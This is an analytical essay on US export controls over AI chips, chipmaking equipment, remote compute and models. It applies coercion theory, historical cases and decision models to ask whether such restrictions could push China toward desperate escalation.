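# When Rival States Read AI Restrictions as Threats to Their Survival

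## AI restrictions, coercion and the argument to be tested

Export controls are legal rules that ban sending a good, technology or service to certain foreign buyers, or require a licence to do so. Governments have used them for decades to keep weapons, and the means of making them, from their rivals. In October 2022 the United States extended them to the chips used for advanced artificial intelligence and the machines that make those chips. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the goal was to slow Chinese advances in AI. The United States has since widened the controls, though it has also loosened some of them.

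American officials present these restrictions as protection for national security. Leaders in Beijing could instead see them as an attempt to hold China down permanently, or even as a threat to the survival of the state and its ruling party. Strategists call a threat of that kind existential, which in this debate means a threat to a state or regime rather than to humanity. The worry is that a government that believes it faces such a threat, and sees little left to lose, may escalate by taking a more harmful kind of action than before or by extending the conflict to a new place or domain. If that worry is sound, a practical question is whether the government imposing the restrictions can lower the risk by showing that its aims are limited.

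### Why compute is the lever

Developers train AI models by running vast numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and they need more chips to serve the finished models to users. This computing power is called compute. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas put the training of GPT-4 in 2023 at roughly 25,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most of this work, and cited expert estimates that a single leading model could need millions of them by 2030. Algorithms and data matter too, but they are easy to transfer, while chips have to be manufactured, shipped and installed. For that reason, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for managing the rivalry over AI, recommends that governments guard chips the way they guard enriched uranium.

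Almost every step of the AI chip supply chain depends on a few suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes an estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips. The American company Nvidia leads the market for these AI chips. In CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, Gregory Allen describes a Georgetown University review of 21,088 Chinese military contracts from 2020, in which every purchase of AI chips specified an American product. Allen also reports that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together account for nearly 90% of world sales of advanced chipmaking equipment. The Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns onto silicon.

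*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power that developers use for the most advanced systems. China is therefore both the main target of the restrictions and one of the two big holders of the computing power they restrict, which weighs against describing it as helpless.

### From chips to sabotage

The mildest measure is a limit on finished chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, sets performance thresholds and requires a licence to export chips above them. The target can still buy weaker chips and design its own. The restrictions also change. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) records President Trump's December 2025 announcement that Nvidia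 could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip. A month later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. The most advanced chips remain off limits.

Limits on chipmaking tools are more severe than limits on chips, because they block the obvious response to a chip ban, which is to make the chips at home. Allen argued that China would have to rebuild nearly a dozen kinds of extremely complicated machine before it could make an advanced chip, and that it could spend a trillion dollars and still fail. This overstated the difficulty, at least for chips a step or two behind the best. Harithas points out that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC reached a fairly advanced production standard in 2022 with older equipment, by printing each layer in several passes. Members of Congress want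 to tighten the limits on tools. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) describes an April 2026 bill that would bring Dutch and Japanese rules into line with American ones. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the bill would stop ASML from servicing machines in China as well as selling them there. A servicing ban is harsher than a sales ban because it affects equipment the target has already bought.

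A company can use chips it does not own by renting time on them over the internet, in another country's data centre. The *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) from ARI, an advocacy group that wants tighter rules, cites a Barron's report that the Chinese company Tencent, which is not allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, had secured the use of 15,000 of them through a Japanese cloud provider. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets such arrangements. BIS (2026) says the rule will stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do this business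 have 90 days to get a licence.

Washington has also restricted access to the models themselves. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, a leading American developer, that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. The department lifted the controls within three weeks, after the company had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Allies lost access too, and the apparent trigger was a way round the models' safety guardrails that exposed their hacking abilities, so the measure was hardly aimed at China in particular.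 But it established that Washington can turn off a running model by letter, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect the precedent to spread.

All of these measures work through companies, whether the restricting state's own, its allies' or intermediaries in third countries. Sabotage reaches into the rival's territory. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls its version of this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to disable any rival's bid for AI dominance by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by physical attack on data centres. Sabotage clearly belongs at the top of the scale. The ranking below it is loose, since three weeks without a model may harm a country much less than ten years without lithography machines.

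### Coercion and denial

How far any of these measures corners a target depends partly on what the target could do to end the measure. The terms for describing this come from the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *Coercion Theory*, Biddle (2020) traces the modern study of coercion to Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966).

Deterrence uses a threat to stop someone from doing what he has not yet done. In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter, Schelling gives the example of a driver who parks his car across another driver's path. He can stay there indefinitely, and the other driver decides whether they collide. Compellence, Schelling's term, uses a threat or pressure to make someone act or stop what he is doing. For example, a landlord who wants a tenant out turns off the water and electricity and waits. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence because it needs a deadline,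 it raises the question of how much compliance is enough, and the person who gives way does so visibly.

Another distinction concerns how force gets its result. Schelling's opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, contrasts forcible action with the power to hurt, which strategists now mostly call denial and punishment. Walls and armed guards around a house are denial, because they keep a burglar out whatever he wants. Schelling remarks that forcible action works against weeds and floods as well as against armies. Punishment needs a victim with something to lose. The prospect of prison deters the burglar only if he minds prison and knows that he can stay out of it by behaving.

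A coercive threat also needs an assurance that a target which complies or holds back will escape the penalty. "One more step and I shoot" is a deterrent threat only if the man who stops does not get shot. Schelling gave an example from home. He would keep one of his children in line with the vague prospect of his anger, until another child pointed out that "Daddy's mad already", and the threat no longer worked. Similarly, the sender must be able to stop or reverse pressure meant to compel, or the target has no reason to give in. Such pressure also cannot continue indefinitely, because it may exhaust the opponent until "he has nothing left to lose".

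In June 1945 French troops under Charles de Gaulle were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied wishes. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew, and it did. The US chip controls of October 2022 carried no equivalent demand. In Allen's account, China's leaders had already decided to free themselves of American technology, and there was no realistic chance of persuading them otherwise. The controls therefore aimed to block both parts of China's plan, which was to buy American chips at first and make its own later. Allen supports the policy, so this is a friendly description of its logic. On that description, the controls are purely a policy of denial. They succeed, if they do, by leaving China with less compute, and they were not designed to be lifted in exchange for Chinese concessions.

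The same rule can still coerce somebody else. A data-centre operator in Malaysia can satisfy the November rule by turning Chinese customers away, and the threat of losing its chip supply gives it a strong reason to do so. For Beijing, the operator's compliance is still denial, because Chinese customers lose access to the data centre. Schelling described the same dual effect in the bombing of London, which terrorised the people being bombed and which Churchill saw as a cause of inefficiency.

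Denial gives a state no terms to accept, but that does not make it more dangerous than a threat. A locked door gives a burglar no terms either, and burglars usually go elsewhere rather than burn the house down. A state might respond differently if it believed it could not survive without the AI it was denied.

American policy has also mixed denial with bargaining. Once officials decide licences case by case, a president can trade them for concessions. In ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, Trump suggests that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on a Singapore firm to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Investigators suspect the firm of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis from December 2026, Rhodium Group describes one future in which Washington bargains over access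 and another in which it enforces denial as fully as it can, and thinks an inconsistent mix of the two is most likely. Bargaining at least gives the target something it can do, but the target may still fear further demands because, as Schelling observed, a promise not to ask for more is hard to demonstrate in advance.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that restrictions on AI could drive a rival to desperate measures, and that reassurance could prevent it, breaks down into five premises.

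1. The restriction causes the target a serious loss. Evidence that the target can replace what it has lost, or soon make up the delay, would count against this. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, leans that way, judging that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. But a delay could be grave if it fell in the years that decided the contest, and analysts disagree about whether there will be such years.

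2. The target reads the loss as a threat to its survival. States absorb large losses all the time and file them under trade, or prestige. Speeches, internal documents and budgets that treat the restrictions as an expensive nuisance, or as a useful spur to self-reliance, would count against it.

3. A state that fears for its survival accepts risks it would otherwise refuse. A record of states under extreme pressure that gave way, waited or adapted when they could have gambled would count against it.

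4. The target has an escalatory option that it thinks might help. Desperation alone is not enough, since an attack that destroys a chip factory does not deliver any chips. If every available option left the target with less compute and its rival's lead intact, and its leaders knew it, the premise would fail.

5. Signals of limited aims can break the chain. Such signals may need to be costly ones, which a government with wider aims would not care to copy. Evidence that targets disbelieve them, or believe them and escalate regardless, would count against it.

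The first four premises form a chain, and each has to hold given the ones before it. If each did so with a probability of 70%, a figure chosen purely for illustration, all four would hold with a probability of about 24%. That would still be an alarming risk if the result were war, but it is much less certain than people sometimes make the argument sound.

Retaliation alone does not confirm the chain. A government that retaliates because it has strong leverage, and expects to win a concession by using it, is bargaining as Schelling described. A desperate government would make a move with poor odds, which it would have rejected if it had thought it could safely wait.

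The fifth premise faces a particular difficulty when the restriction is pure denial. An assurance normally promises the target that it will not be harmed if it complies. Pure denial gives the target no way to comply, so the restricting government can promise only to limit the restriction, for example to certain chips, and not to extend it to the wider economy or the regime itself. The target then has to believe its rival's statement about how far the rival intends to go, while the restriction remains in force.

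## What makes a restriction a threat to survival

In the argument about AI restrictions, a threat is existential if it carries a serious chance that the state will cease to exist as an independent country or that its regime will lose power. This is narrower than the way politicians use the word, which they have applied to trade deficits, elections and fishing quotas. Leaders act on their own estimate of that chance, which may be too high or too low.

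### Four losses that people run together

Ceasing to exist is the most serious loss a state can suffer, and the rarest. In 1940 Joseph Stalin threatened Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania with invasion, ousted their leaders and annexed all three.

A regime can fall while the country survives. Fortune (2026) describes regime change as an effort by outsiders to transform another state's system of rule, which goes further than changing its policies or replacing its leader. Venezuela illustrates the difference. American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, but his vice-president took over and much of the old government stayed in office. In a very personal dictatorship, however, a threat to the leader may amount to a threat to the regime.

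A country can lose its rank as a great power and still survive. Britain gave up most of its empire in the decades after 1945 but kept its parliament, monarchy and independence. Losing a single capability is usually an even smaller loss. Britain cancelled its satellite launcher in 1971 and has since relied mostly on other countries' rockets.

Under the definition used here, only the end of the state or the fall of the regime is existential. A chip ban directly causes the loss of a capability, or a delay in getting one. To show that this threatens survival, one has to explain how weaker AI would make China lose its rank, and how that loss would bring down the party or the state. One explanation is that AI might give the leading country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every rival and keep that position. A domestic explanation is that a party that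 justifies its rule by promising national greatness may not survive a visible failure to deliver it. The Soviet Union lost its rank, its ruling party and its existence within about two years, so neither explanation can be dismissed. But many countries have fallen behind in an important technology without their regime or state collapsing.

### Aim, effect and trajectory

A threat can be existential because of what the sender wants, even if the sender fails. Downes and O'Rourke (2025) recall in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela* that Washington repeatedly tried to kill Fidel Castro. He died of natural causes at 90.

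A measure can also endanger a regime that the sender would be content to leave alone. *Here We Go Again*, a 2025 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, describes the dilemma of a leader facing a foreign demand. If he concedes, he looks weak and invites a challenge at home, and if he resists, the foreigners may overthrow him. Even a demand about policy can therefore put a regime at risk. Saddam Hussein dodged weapons inspectors in the 1990s because he did not want his enemies to learn which weapons he lacked. The weaker a leader's hold on power, the less likely he is to back down, according to Penn Press' *Three Lessons from the History of Foreign-Imposed Regime Change*.

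This dilemma applies less to a chip ban that comes with no demand, because nobody in Beijing has to give way in public. To endanger the party, the ban would have to work more slowly, through lost growth or a weaker army.

Giving in to a demand can do a state little harm at first and still endanger its survival later. In the autumn of 1939, Stalin wanted Finland to give him a naval base at Hanko, several islands and a change to the border near Leningrad. Todd Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* explains that he hoped to protect Leningrad from a German attack. Finland could have survived without these places, but its leaders had to guess what Stalin would ask for once he had them. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania let him station troops in their countries that autumn and had lost their independence by the following August. Finland refused, fought for more than three months, and gave up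 more land than Stalin had originally demanded, but it kept its independence. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have left Finland alone if it had agreed to his demands.

If a chip ban threatens a government's survival at all, the danger comes after several years of having less compute than a rival, not when a shipment of processors fails to arrive. Judging that danger requires a forecast of what AI will be able to do by then.

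### The same ban with three explanations

If Washington banned the export of certain chips to China, the president could say that the aim was to slow China's weapons programmes, to keep a permanent US lead in AI, or to bring down the Communist Party. The list of chips, the licence rules and the penalties would be the same in each case.

Suppose that before the speech, Beijing's analysts see a 60% chance that Washington wants to slow weapons programmes, a 30% chance that it wants a permanent lead and a 10% chance that it wants to bring down the party. These numbers are invented for illustration.

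If the president talks about weapons, the analysts learn almost nothing. A government that only cared about weapons would give the same speech as one that wanted the party gone, because the speech reassures allies and keeps the target calm. The odds stay at 60, 30 and 10. The analysts could check whether the ban fits its stated purpose, but the same chip can train a model for guiding missiles or one for recommending products, so even an honest attempt to slow weapons programmes would hit civilian companies.

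If the president talks about a permanent lead, the analysts can more or less rule out that Washington cares only about weapons, because a government with that aim would have no reason to alarm Beijing like this. The odds between the two remaining aims are 30 to 10, which gives an estimated 75% chance that Washington wants a permanent lead and a 25% chance that it wants to bring down the party. The second estimate has risen from 10%, even though the president never mentioned the party. The analysts can also expect the ban to tighten, since Washington would have to restore its lead every time China caught up.

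The third speech leaves little doubt that the aim is to topple the Chinese government. But a chip ban is a poor tool for that, and Beijing would probably worry more about what came next, such as sanctions on its banks or money for its dissidents. Its analysts would also reinterpret older American measures.

Real politicians are careless and often speak for audiences at home. Suppose a government that only cared about weapons would boast of a permanent lead half as often as the other two would. After hearing the boast, the analysts should put the chance that Washington wants the party gone at about 14%, only slightly above their starting estimate. Even so, alarming statements change the estimate more than calming ones do, because a hostile government has good reason to make calming statements too.

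### How targets respond to demands on their survival

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011), the best-known collection of military threats, contains 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change the status quo in some material way and threatened force if it refused. The target complied in full in 87 of them, or 41%. The demands involved territory in 123 episodes, policy in 99, and the target's leaders or regime in only 23. Sechser gives no separate success rate for those 23, so the overall figures don't show whether such demands fail more often than others.

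Strong states have a surprisingly poor record of getting their way through threats. Challengers that outspent their targets on their armed forces succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 60% for challengers that spent less. Nuclear-armed states that threatened states without nuclear weapons got their way in 6 of 33 cases. In two of those six, the Dominican Republic in 1961 and Haiti in the 1990s, the United States wanted the country's leaders to leave. So a demand for a change of rulers can succeed, at least when a superpower makes the demand of a small Caribbean neighbour.

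*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) attributes the pattern to reputation. A state that gives in once can expect further demands, and it considers this when deciding whether to give in. The challenger could make up for this by asking for less or offering something in return, but strong challengers tend to underestimate how much giving in would damage the target's reputation, so they offer too little.

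Sechser later worked through the logic in a simple model. A challenger has a 50% chance of winning a war over a disputed asset, and fighting would cost the target the equivalent of 30% of the asset's value. Fighting is therefore worth 50 minus 30, or 20% of the asset, to the target. If this is the last dispute the two will ever have, the target will hand over up to 80% to avoid a war.

Now suppose that a second dispute is coming, half as important as the first, and that the challenger does not know how tough the target is. A tough target would suffer costs of only 10% and would give up no more than 60%. A weak target that resists now can pass for a tough one and face a smaller demand next time, so it refuses to give up more than 70% in the first dispute. If the second dispute matters as much as the first, that limit falls to 60%, and the weak target behaves like a tough one. A state therefore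 has the strongest reason to resist now when it expects a later dispute to put its survival at stake.

Another post on Duck of Minerva points out that the data, taken at face value, make military weakness look like an advantage in coercion, which is hard to believe. Sechser answers that strong states demand more because a war would hurt them less if the target refused. That seems right, but it also means that the raw percentages compare demands of different sizes. They also leave out cases in which a weak state gave way before anyone threatened it.

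Haun (2015) argues in *Coercion, Survival, and War* that weak states resist when a demand threatens the survival of the state, the regime or the leader, even if they have little hope of winning. He studied 30 crises between the United States and much weaker states. The United States tried coercion in 23 of them and succeeded about half the time. About half of the failures ended only in war. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro cite a review with a stricter standard of success, which found no complete successes in 15 prominent cases of American coercive diplomacy.

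The record is clearest for demands that a leader step down. According to Downes and O'Rourke, threats of force have removed leaders only in tiny states that a great power could easily invade, such as the Baltic states in 1940 and Nicaragua in 1909–10. Covert methods did little better. O'Rourke examined 64 American attempts at covert regime change during the Cold War and found that backing foreign dissidents toppled the government in only about a tenth of cases. In October 2025, Downes and O'Rourke thought it unlikely that threats or airstrikes would make Maduro flee. He did not, and the United States had to send soldiers to capture him. Pauly, in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, finds that coercion is more likely to succeed when the coercing state drops a demand for regime change.

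These findings support the common-sense view that governments rarely agree to their own removal, but they are weaker evidence about AI restrictions. Only 20 of the 242 pairs of opposing states in Sechser's data consist of two major powers. The data would not include a chip ban with no demand attached. Most of these studies measure whether the target gave in, and a state that refuses to give in may do nothing further rather than start a war.

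### Why states overestimate hostility

The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of how two states can frighten each other without either wanting a fight. In his spiral model, set out in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), one state takes a step to protect itself. Its neighbour cannot see the motive and knows only that it has become less safe, so it responds in kind. The first state knows it meant no harm and assumes the neighbour knows this too. It therefore concludes that the neighbour is hostile and takes another step, and each round seems to confirm what both sides feared.

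Jervis traced this partly to common habits of mind. People find their own good intentions obvious, so American officials who think of chip controls as self-defence tend to see Chinese retaliation as aggression. People also think other governments are more united and calculating than they are. President Trump agreed to sales of H200 chips to China in December 2025, and four months later members of Congress introduced a bill to tighten the limits on chipmaking tools. An American would recognise an ordinary disagreement between branches of government, but an analyst in Beijing might see a plan to keep China buying American chips while denying it the machines to make its own.

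Jervis also noticed that states overestimate how much other states' actions are aimed at them. When Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, its allies lost access as well, but a Chinese reader could still have seen the episode as a rehearsal for cutting off China. People also fit new evidence to what they already believe. Chinese officials have long described the controls as containment, and someone who is sure of that can see a relaxation as a trick.

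Pomeroy (2025) argues in *The Damocles Delusion* that a sense of power inflates the perception of threat. If so, China's strength may make it easier to frighten.

The spiral model does not fit every rivalry, and Jervis set it beside what he called the deterrence model, in which the other side really is aggressive and takes concessions as a sign of weakness, as Germany did in the 1930s. The chip dispute falls somewhere between the two. Beijing would be right to conclude that Washington wants to keep China behind in AI, since American supporters of the controls say so openly. If Beijing is making a mistake, it is inferring from this that Washington wants the party gone. Even that fear has some historical basis. Al Majalla's *American-led regime change is usually disastrous* reports Downes's count of about 120 forced removals of foreign leaders between 1816 and 2011, nearly a third of them by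 the United States. But no outside power has ever overthrown the government of a country with nuclear weapons, and China has hundreds of them.

### Telling belief from rhetoric

A sceptic will object that regimes often call restrictions a threat to their survival because they gain by it. Sechser notes that leaders exaggerate their resolve to get better offers. Such claims can also help them at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) observed that a foreign military threat lets a dictator pose as the defender of the nation and smear his opponents as enemy agents. A ruler might welcome a chip ban for the same reason, while privately considering it merely a nuisance.

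The objection is a good one, and more speeches will not settle it. What leaders say in private is better evidence, but historians usually learn of it decades too late. Spending is easier to observe. A government that fears for its survival should be willing to divert money from other priorities, or to make its companies use worse domestic chips when better foreign ones are available. But a government that merely wanted a chip industry might do the same. The risks a government accepts are better evidence than its spending, especially if they make no sense as industrial policy.

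Another test is whether a government will trade away its objection. A government that believed a restriction threatened its survival would not accept it in return for a tariff cut. If a government calls a restriction intolerable in March and drops the subject in May in exchange for a trade concession, it was probably bargaining all along.

A state's preparations may be the best guide to whether it believes its survival is threatened, and they are often quiet. In December 1989 Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama, declared a state of war with the United States, but he ignored the signs that an invasion was coming and, according to Duck of Minerva, spent the night before it with a prostitute. In October 1939 Finland called up its reservists for what it described as extra training. Seven weeks later it was at war with the Soviet Union, which had more than forty times its population.

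## Why a state with nothing to lose may escalate

The third premise of the argument is that a state that fears for its survival will accept risks it would otherwise refuse. Fear does not always have this effect, but scholars have three explanations of how it could. The first is that threats stop restraining a state that expects to suffer anyway. The second is that a gamble with little chance of success can become a doomed leader's best remaining option. The third is a psychological explanation, in which people who see themselves as losing take bets that a calmer person would turn down. The phrase "nothing to lose" covers all three, but they apply in different circumstances and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

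### Punishment that will come anyway

An example shows why a threat needs the assurance that Schelling described. Suppose a government thinks crippling sanctions are 90% likely if it blockades an island and 10% likely if it doesn't. The blockade would raise the chance of sanctions by 80 percentage points, which is a strong reason not to try it. If the government comes to believe that sanctions are 85% likely even without a blockade, the blockade adds only five points. The threat then loses most of its deterrent effect, even though the sanctions are as severe as before and the rival is just as willing to impose them.

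Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) illustrates the point with the Fool in *King Lear*, who faces a whipping for telling the truth, for lying, and sometimes for keeping quiet, so he says what he likes. Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma" in which the steps a government takes to make its threat believable also make it harder to believe that the government will hold off if the target complies. American governments seem to give little thought to assurances. By Pauly's count, US National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain an average of thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

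Targets have several reasons to expect punishment whatever they do. They may face many demands at once, so conceding one brings no relief. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa's leaders faced pressure both to give up nuclear weapons and to end apartheid, and they concluded that a nuclear concession would not get the sanctions lifted. A target may also face several opponents, and a deal with one does not bind the others. Or it may fear that a concession will reveal something new and bring further threats. Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programmes after the Gulf War, but admitted only what it thought its enemies already knew. During the 1990s, its leaders decided that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose sanctions without inspectors.

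Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, goes further and warns that an unconditional threat may push a state into the act it was meant to prevent. That can happen, but the state also needs a reason to attack. Certain punishment only removes a reason for restraint. The Fool mocks the king but does not attack him, and Saddam defied the inspectors but did not start a war over them.

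In the chip dispute, China has already lost access to the restricted chips, so the threat of losing it no longer restrains Beijing. But Washington can still threaten much more, including sanctions on China's largest banks, a wider trade embargo and military force. Deterrence would fail in this way only if Chinese leaders expected these measures regardless of what they did. It therefore depends less on how severe the chip controls are than on how much further harm China can still avoid.

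### Gambling for resurrection

Economists applied the phrase "gambling for resurrection" to failing banks. Once a bank is insolvent, its owners have lost their stake. If they put the deposits into very risky loans and the loans pay off, they recover that stake. If the loans fail, the depositors or taxpayers cover the loss. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) applies the idea to war. A head of government usually knows far more than the public about a foreign intervention and its prospects. Citizens cannot easily tell an unwise war from an unlucky one, so they tend to judge by results and remove leaders who lose. A leader who is losing therefore expects to be removed if he stops fighting. If he fights on and loses more heavily, he is removed just the same, and other people bear the additional losses.

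The logic is easy to write down. Let 1 be the value to the leader of complete success, and 0 the value of losing everything he cares about, such as his office or his life. Holding back is worth s to him. Escalation succeeds with probability p and costs c, measured on the same scale. If it succeeds he gets 1 − c. If it fails he gets 0, however much it cost, because he has nothing left to pay with. Escalation therefore pays when

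p(1 − c) > s

A gamble with a 20% chance of success, where success is worth 0.7 after a cost of 0.3, has an expected value of 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14. A leader whose position is worth 0.6 if he holds back will refuse it, while one whose position is worth only 0.1 will take the same gamble at the same odds.

The leader's choice depends on his escaping the cost of failure. If he bore the cost whether he won or lost, the gamble would be worth 0.2 − 0.3, or −0.1, and he would refuse it even if holding back were worth nothing.

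If a rival's restriction lowers the value of holding back from 0.6 to 0.5, the leader loses a sixth of what he had but still holds back, because doing so is worth more than three times as much as the gamble. He would need a 71% chance of success to accept any gamble with a cost of 0.3, and a gamble with those odds would not be desperate. A restriction alone would have to destroy more than three quarters of the value of his position before the gamble with a 20% chance of success looked attractive.

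By the same arithmetic, if a collapsing economy or a split in the ruling party had already brought the leader down to 0.15, a restriction that lowered the figure by another 0.02 would be enough to make him escalate. Export controls are therefore most dangerous when they fall on a regime already in serious trouble for other reasons, and the state of the regime may be a better guide to the risk than the details of the controls.

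Nuclear weapons change the calculation because they can make failure worse than losing office. If failure is worth −0.1 instead of 0, the value of the gamble drops from 0.14 to 0.06, and even the leader at 0.1 refuses it. If failure is worth −1, he needs a 65% chance of success, up from about 14%. This assumes that he cares about something he has not already lost, such as his family, his party or his country. Some leaders do not, but they still need subordinates to carry out their orders, and those subordinates usually have more to lose. In March 1945 Adolf Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories, bridges and railways. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, worked to prevent it, as did many local officials who expected to go on living there.

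The inequality also assumes that the leader chooses only once. In practice he can usually gamble next year instead, so if his odds are steady, he loses little by waiting to see whether his situation improves. If his odds are getting worse, he has reason to act sooner, but that reason is fear of decline, which is separate from having nothing to lose and can lead even a state in a comfortable position to escalate.

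### Which leaders gamble

The best-known evidence comes from how wars end. *Fighting for Survival* (Goemans 2000) examined whether leaders of democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes kept power after a war, lost it, or lost it and also suffered exile, prison or death. Mixed regimes contain several competing groups but shut much of the population out of power. Only their leaders were likely to lose power and also face exile, prison or death after both moderate and disastrous defeats, so they had nothing to gain personally by settling for a moderate defeat. As the theory predicts, wars in which a mixed regime was losing lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides than other wars.

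Leaders of the other two kinds of regime have reasons to end a war that is going badly. According to Goemans's *War and Punishment* (2000), democratic leaders tend to get out early because that placates voters, and autocrats do so because enemies at home might otherwise overthrow them. *War and Punishment* tests the argument on Germany, Britain, France and Russia in the First World War. Imperial Germany had an elected parliament that controlled neither the army nor the choice of chancellor. In January 1917 its leaders decided to let submarines sink merchant ships without warning, knowing that this would probably bring the United States into the war, as it did within three months.

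Even this decision may have come from overconfidence rather than desperation. The German navy had promised that Britain would sue for peace within five months, and some of those who made the decision seem to have believed it. A clearer case of desperation came in October 1918, when the war was plainly lost and German admirals planned a last sortie against the British fleet. Their sailors mutinied, and the German fleet stayed in port.

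These findings concern leaders who are already losing a war, but the chip argument is about whether a leader would start a conflict. The evidence on that question is mixed. Chiozza and Goemans (2003), in *Peace through Insecurity*, found that leaders became less likely to start an international crisis as their risk of losing office rose, the opposite of what gambling for resurrection would suggest. Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, come closer to the theory, arguing that democratic leaders generally avoid disputes but gamble when their risk of removal is unusually high.

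*Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Goemans's later work with Debs, may explain part of the disagreement, because it separates the risk of losing office from what happens to the leader afterwards. It argues that a leader concedes more for peace when the outcome of a dispute has little effect on his hold on power, and when losing power would not be too unpleasant. A president who expects a safe retirement and a general who expects to be executed may be equally likely to lose office, but only the general is close to zero in the inequality.

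China under Xi Jinping looks more like one of Goemans's dictatorships than one of his mixed regimes, since one party holds power and one man dominates the party. If so, a moderate setback should not threaten Xi personally, so he should be able to accept one. But the classification is debatable, and outsiders know little about what would happen to a Chinese leader who was seen to have failed.

Prorok (2013) argues that in civil wars, leaders held responsible for the war are more likely to suffer for losing it, and so have a reason to prolong it. Leaders who can plausibly blame somebody else find it easier to stop. A foreign chip ban is unusually easy to blame on somebody else. A Chinese leader could accept years of slower AI progress and tell the public that the Americans had caused it, which would be largely true, but he would have a harder time explaining a failed war that he had started.

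### Risk-taking when people are losing

Gambling for resurrection need not be a mistake from the leader's own point of view. By contrast, prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is about gambles that are bad even for the person who takes them.

Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. Four out of five took the certain gain, although the gamble was worth more on average. When the choice was between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% chose to gamble, although the gamble now cost more on average. Their explanation, known as prospect theory, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often whatever they regard as normal. They tend to avoid risk when they are ahead of that point and to seek it when they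 are behind.

This could lead a state to escalate well before it reached the threshold in the inequality. We can estimate how much earlier with a formula that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, using values estimated from experiments. In the formula, a loss counts about 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size, each further unit of loss hurts a little less than the one before, and people treat an 80% chance of a loss as if it were about 67%. Suppose the leader in the earlier example regards a position worth 0.6 as normal. He would then take the 20% gamble once holding back was worth less than about 0.24, whereas the threshold in the inequality is 0.14. This is a real increase in danger, but if holding back were worth 0.5, he would still refuse by a wide margin, partly because the dislike of losses that makes him unwilling to accept a decline also makes a total loss look terrible.

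The American political scientist Jack Levy, who did much to bring prospect theory into the study of international relations, argued in the 1990s that leaders will take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain of the same size. He also noted that people get used to gains faster than to losses. After one state takes territory from another, the winner soon regards the land as its own, while the loser still regards it as its own too. Both then believe they are defending what is theirs, so both are willing to take risks for it.

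Levy also identified the main weakness of such explanations, which is that nobody can observe a leader's reference point. When a government takes a risk, an analyst can always find some standard by which it was losing. Beijing might measure its position from the supply of American chips it had before October 2022, from the supply it expected to have by 2030, or from its much weaker position in the 1990s. Compared with the 1990s, it is far ahead. The theory does suggest that withdrawing a concession, such as permission to buy H200 chips, may cause more anger than never granting it, because Chinese buyers will have come to regard the chips as theirs.

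### From the laboratory to the leadership

The laboratory findings are solid. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) repeated 17 of the original 20 problems with 4,098 people in 19 countries, whereas the 1979 study had 64 to 141 people per problem. It reproduced 94% of the results in the pooled data. The sample included 259 people in mainland China, so the pattern is not just a habit of Western students. In separate tests of each problem in each country, 81% of the effects were statistically significant and in the expected direction, but 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

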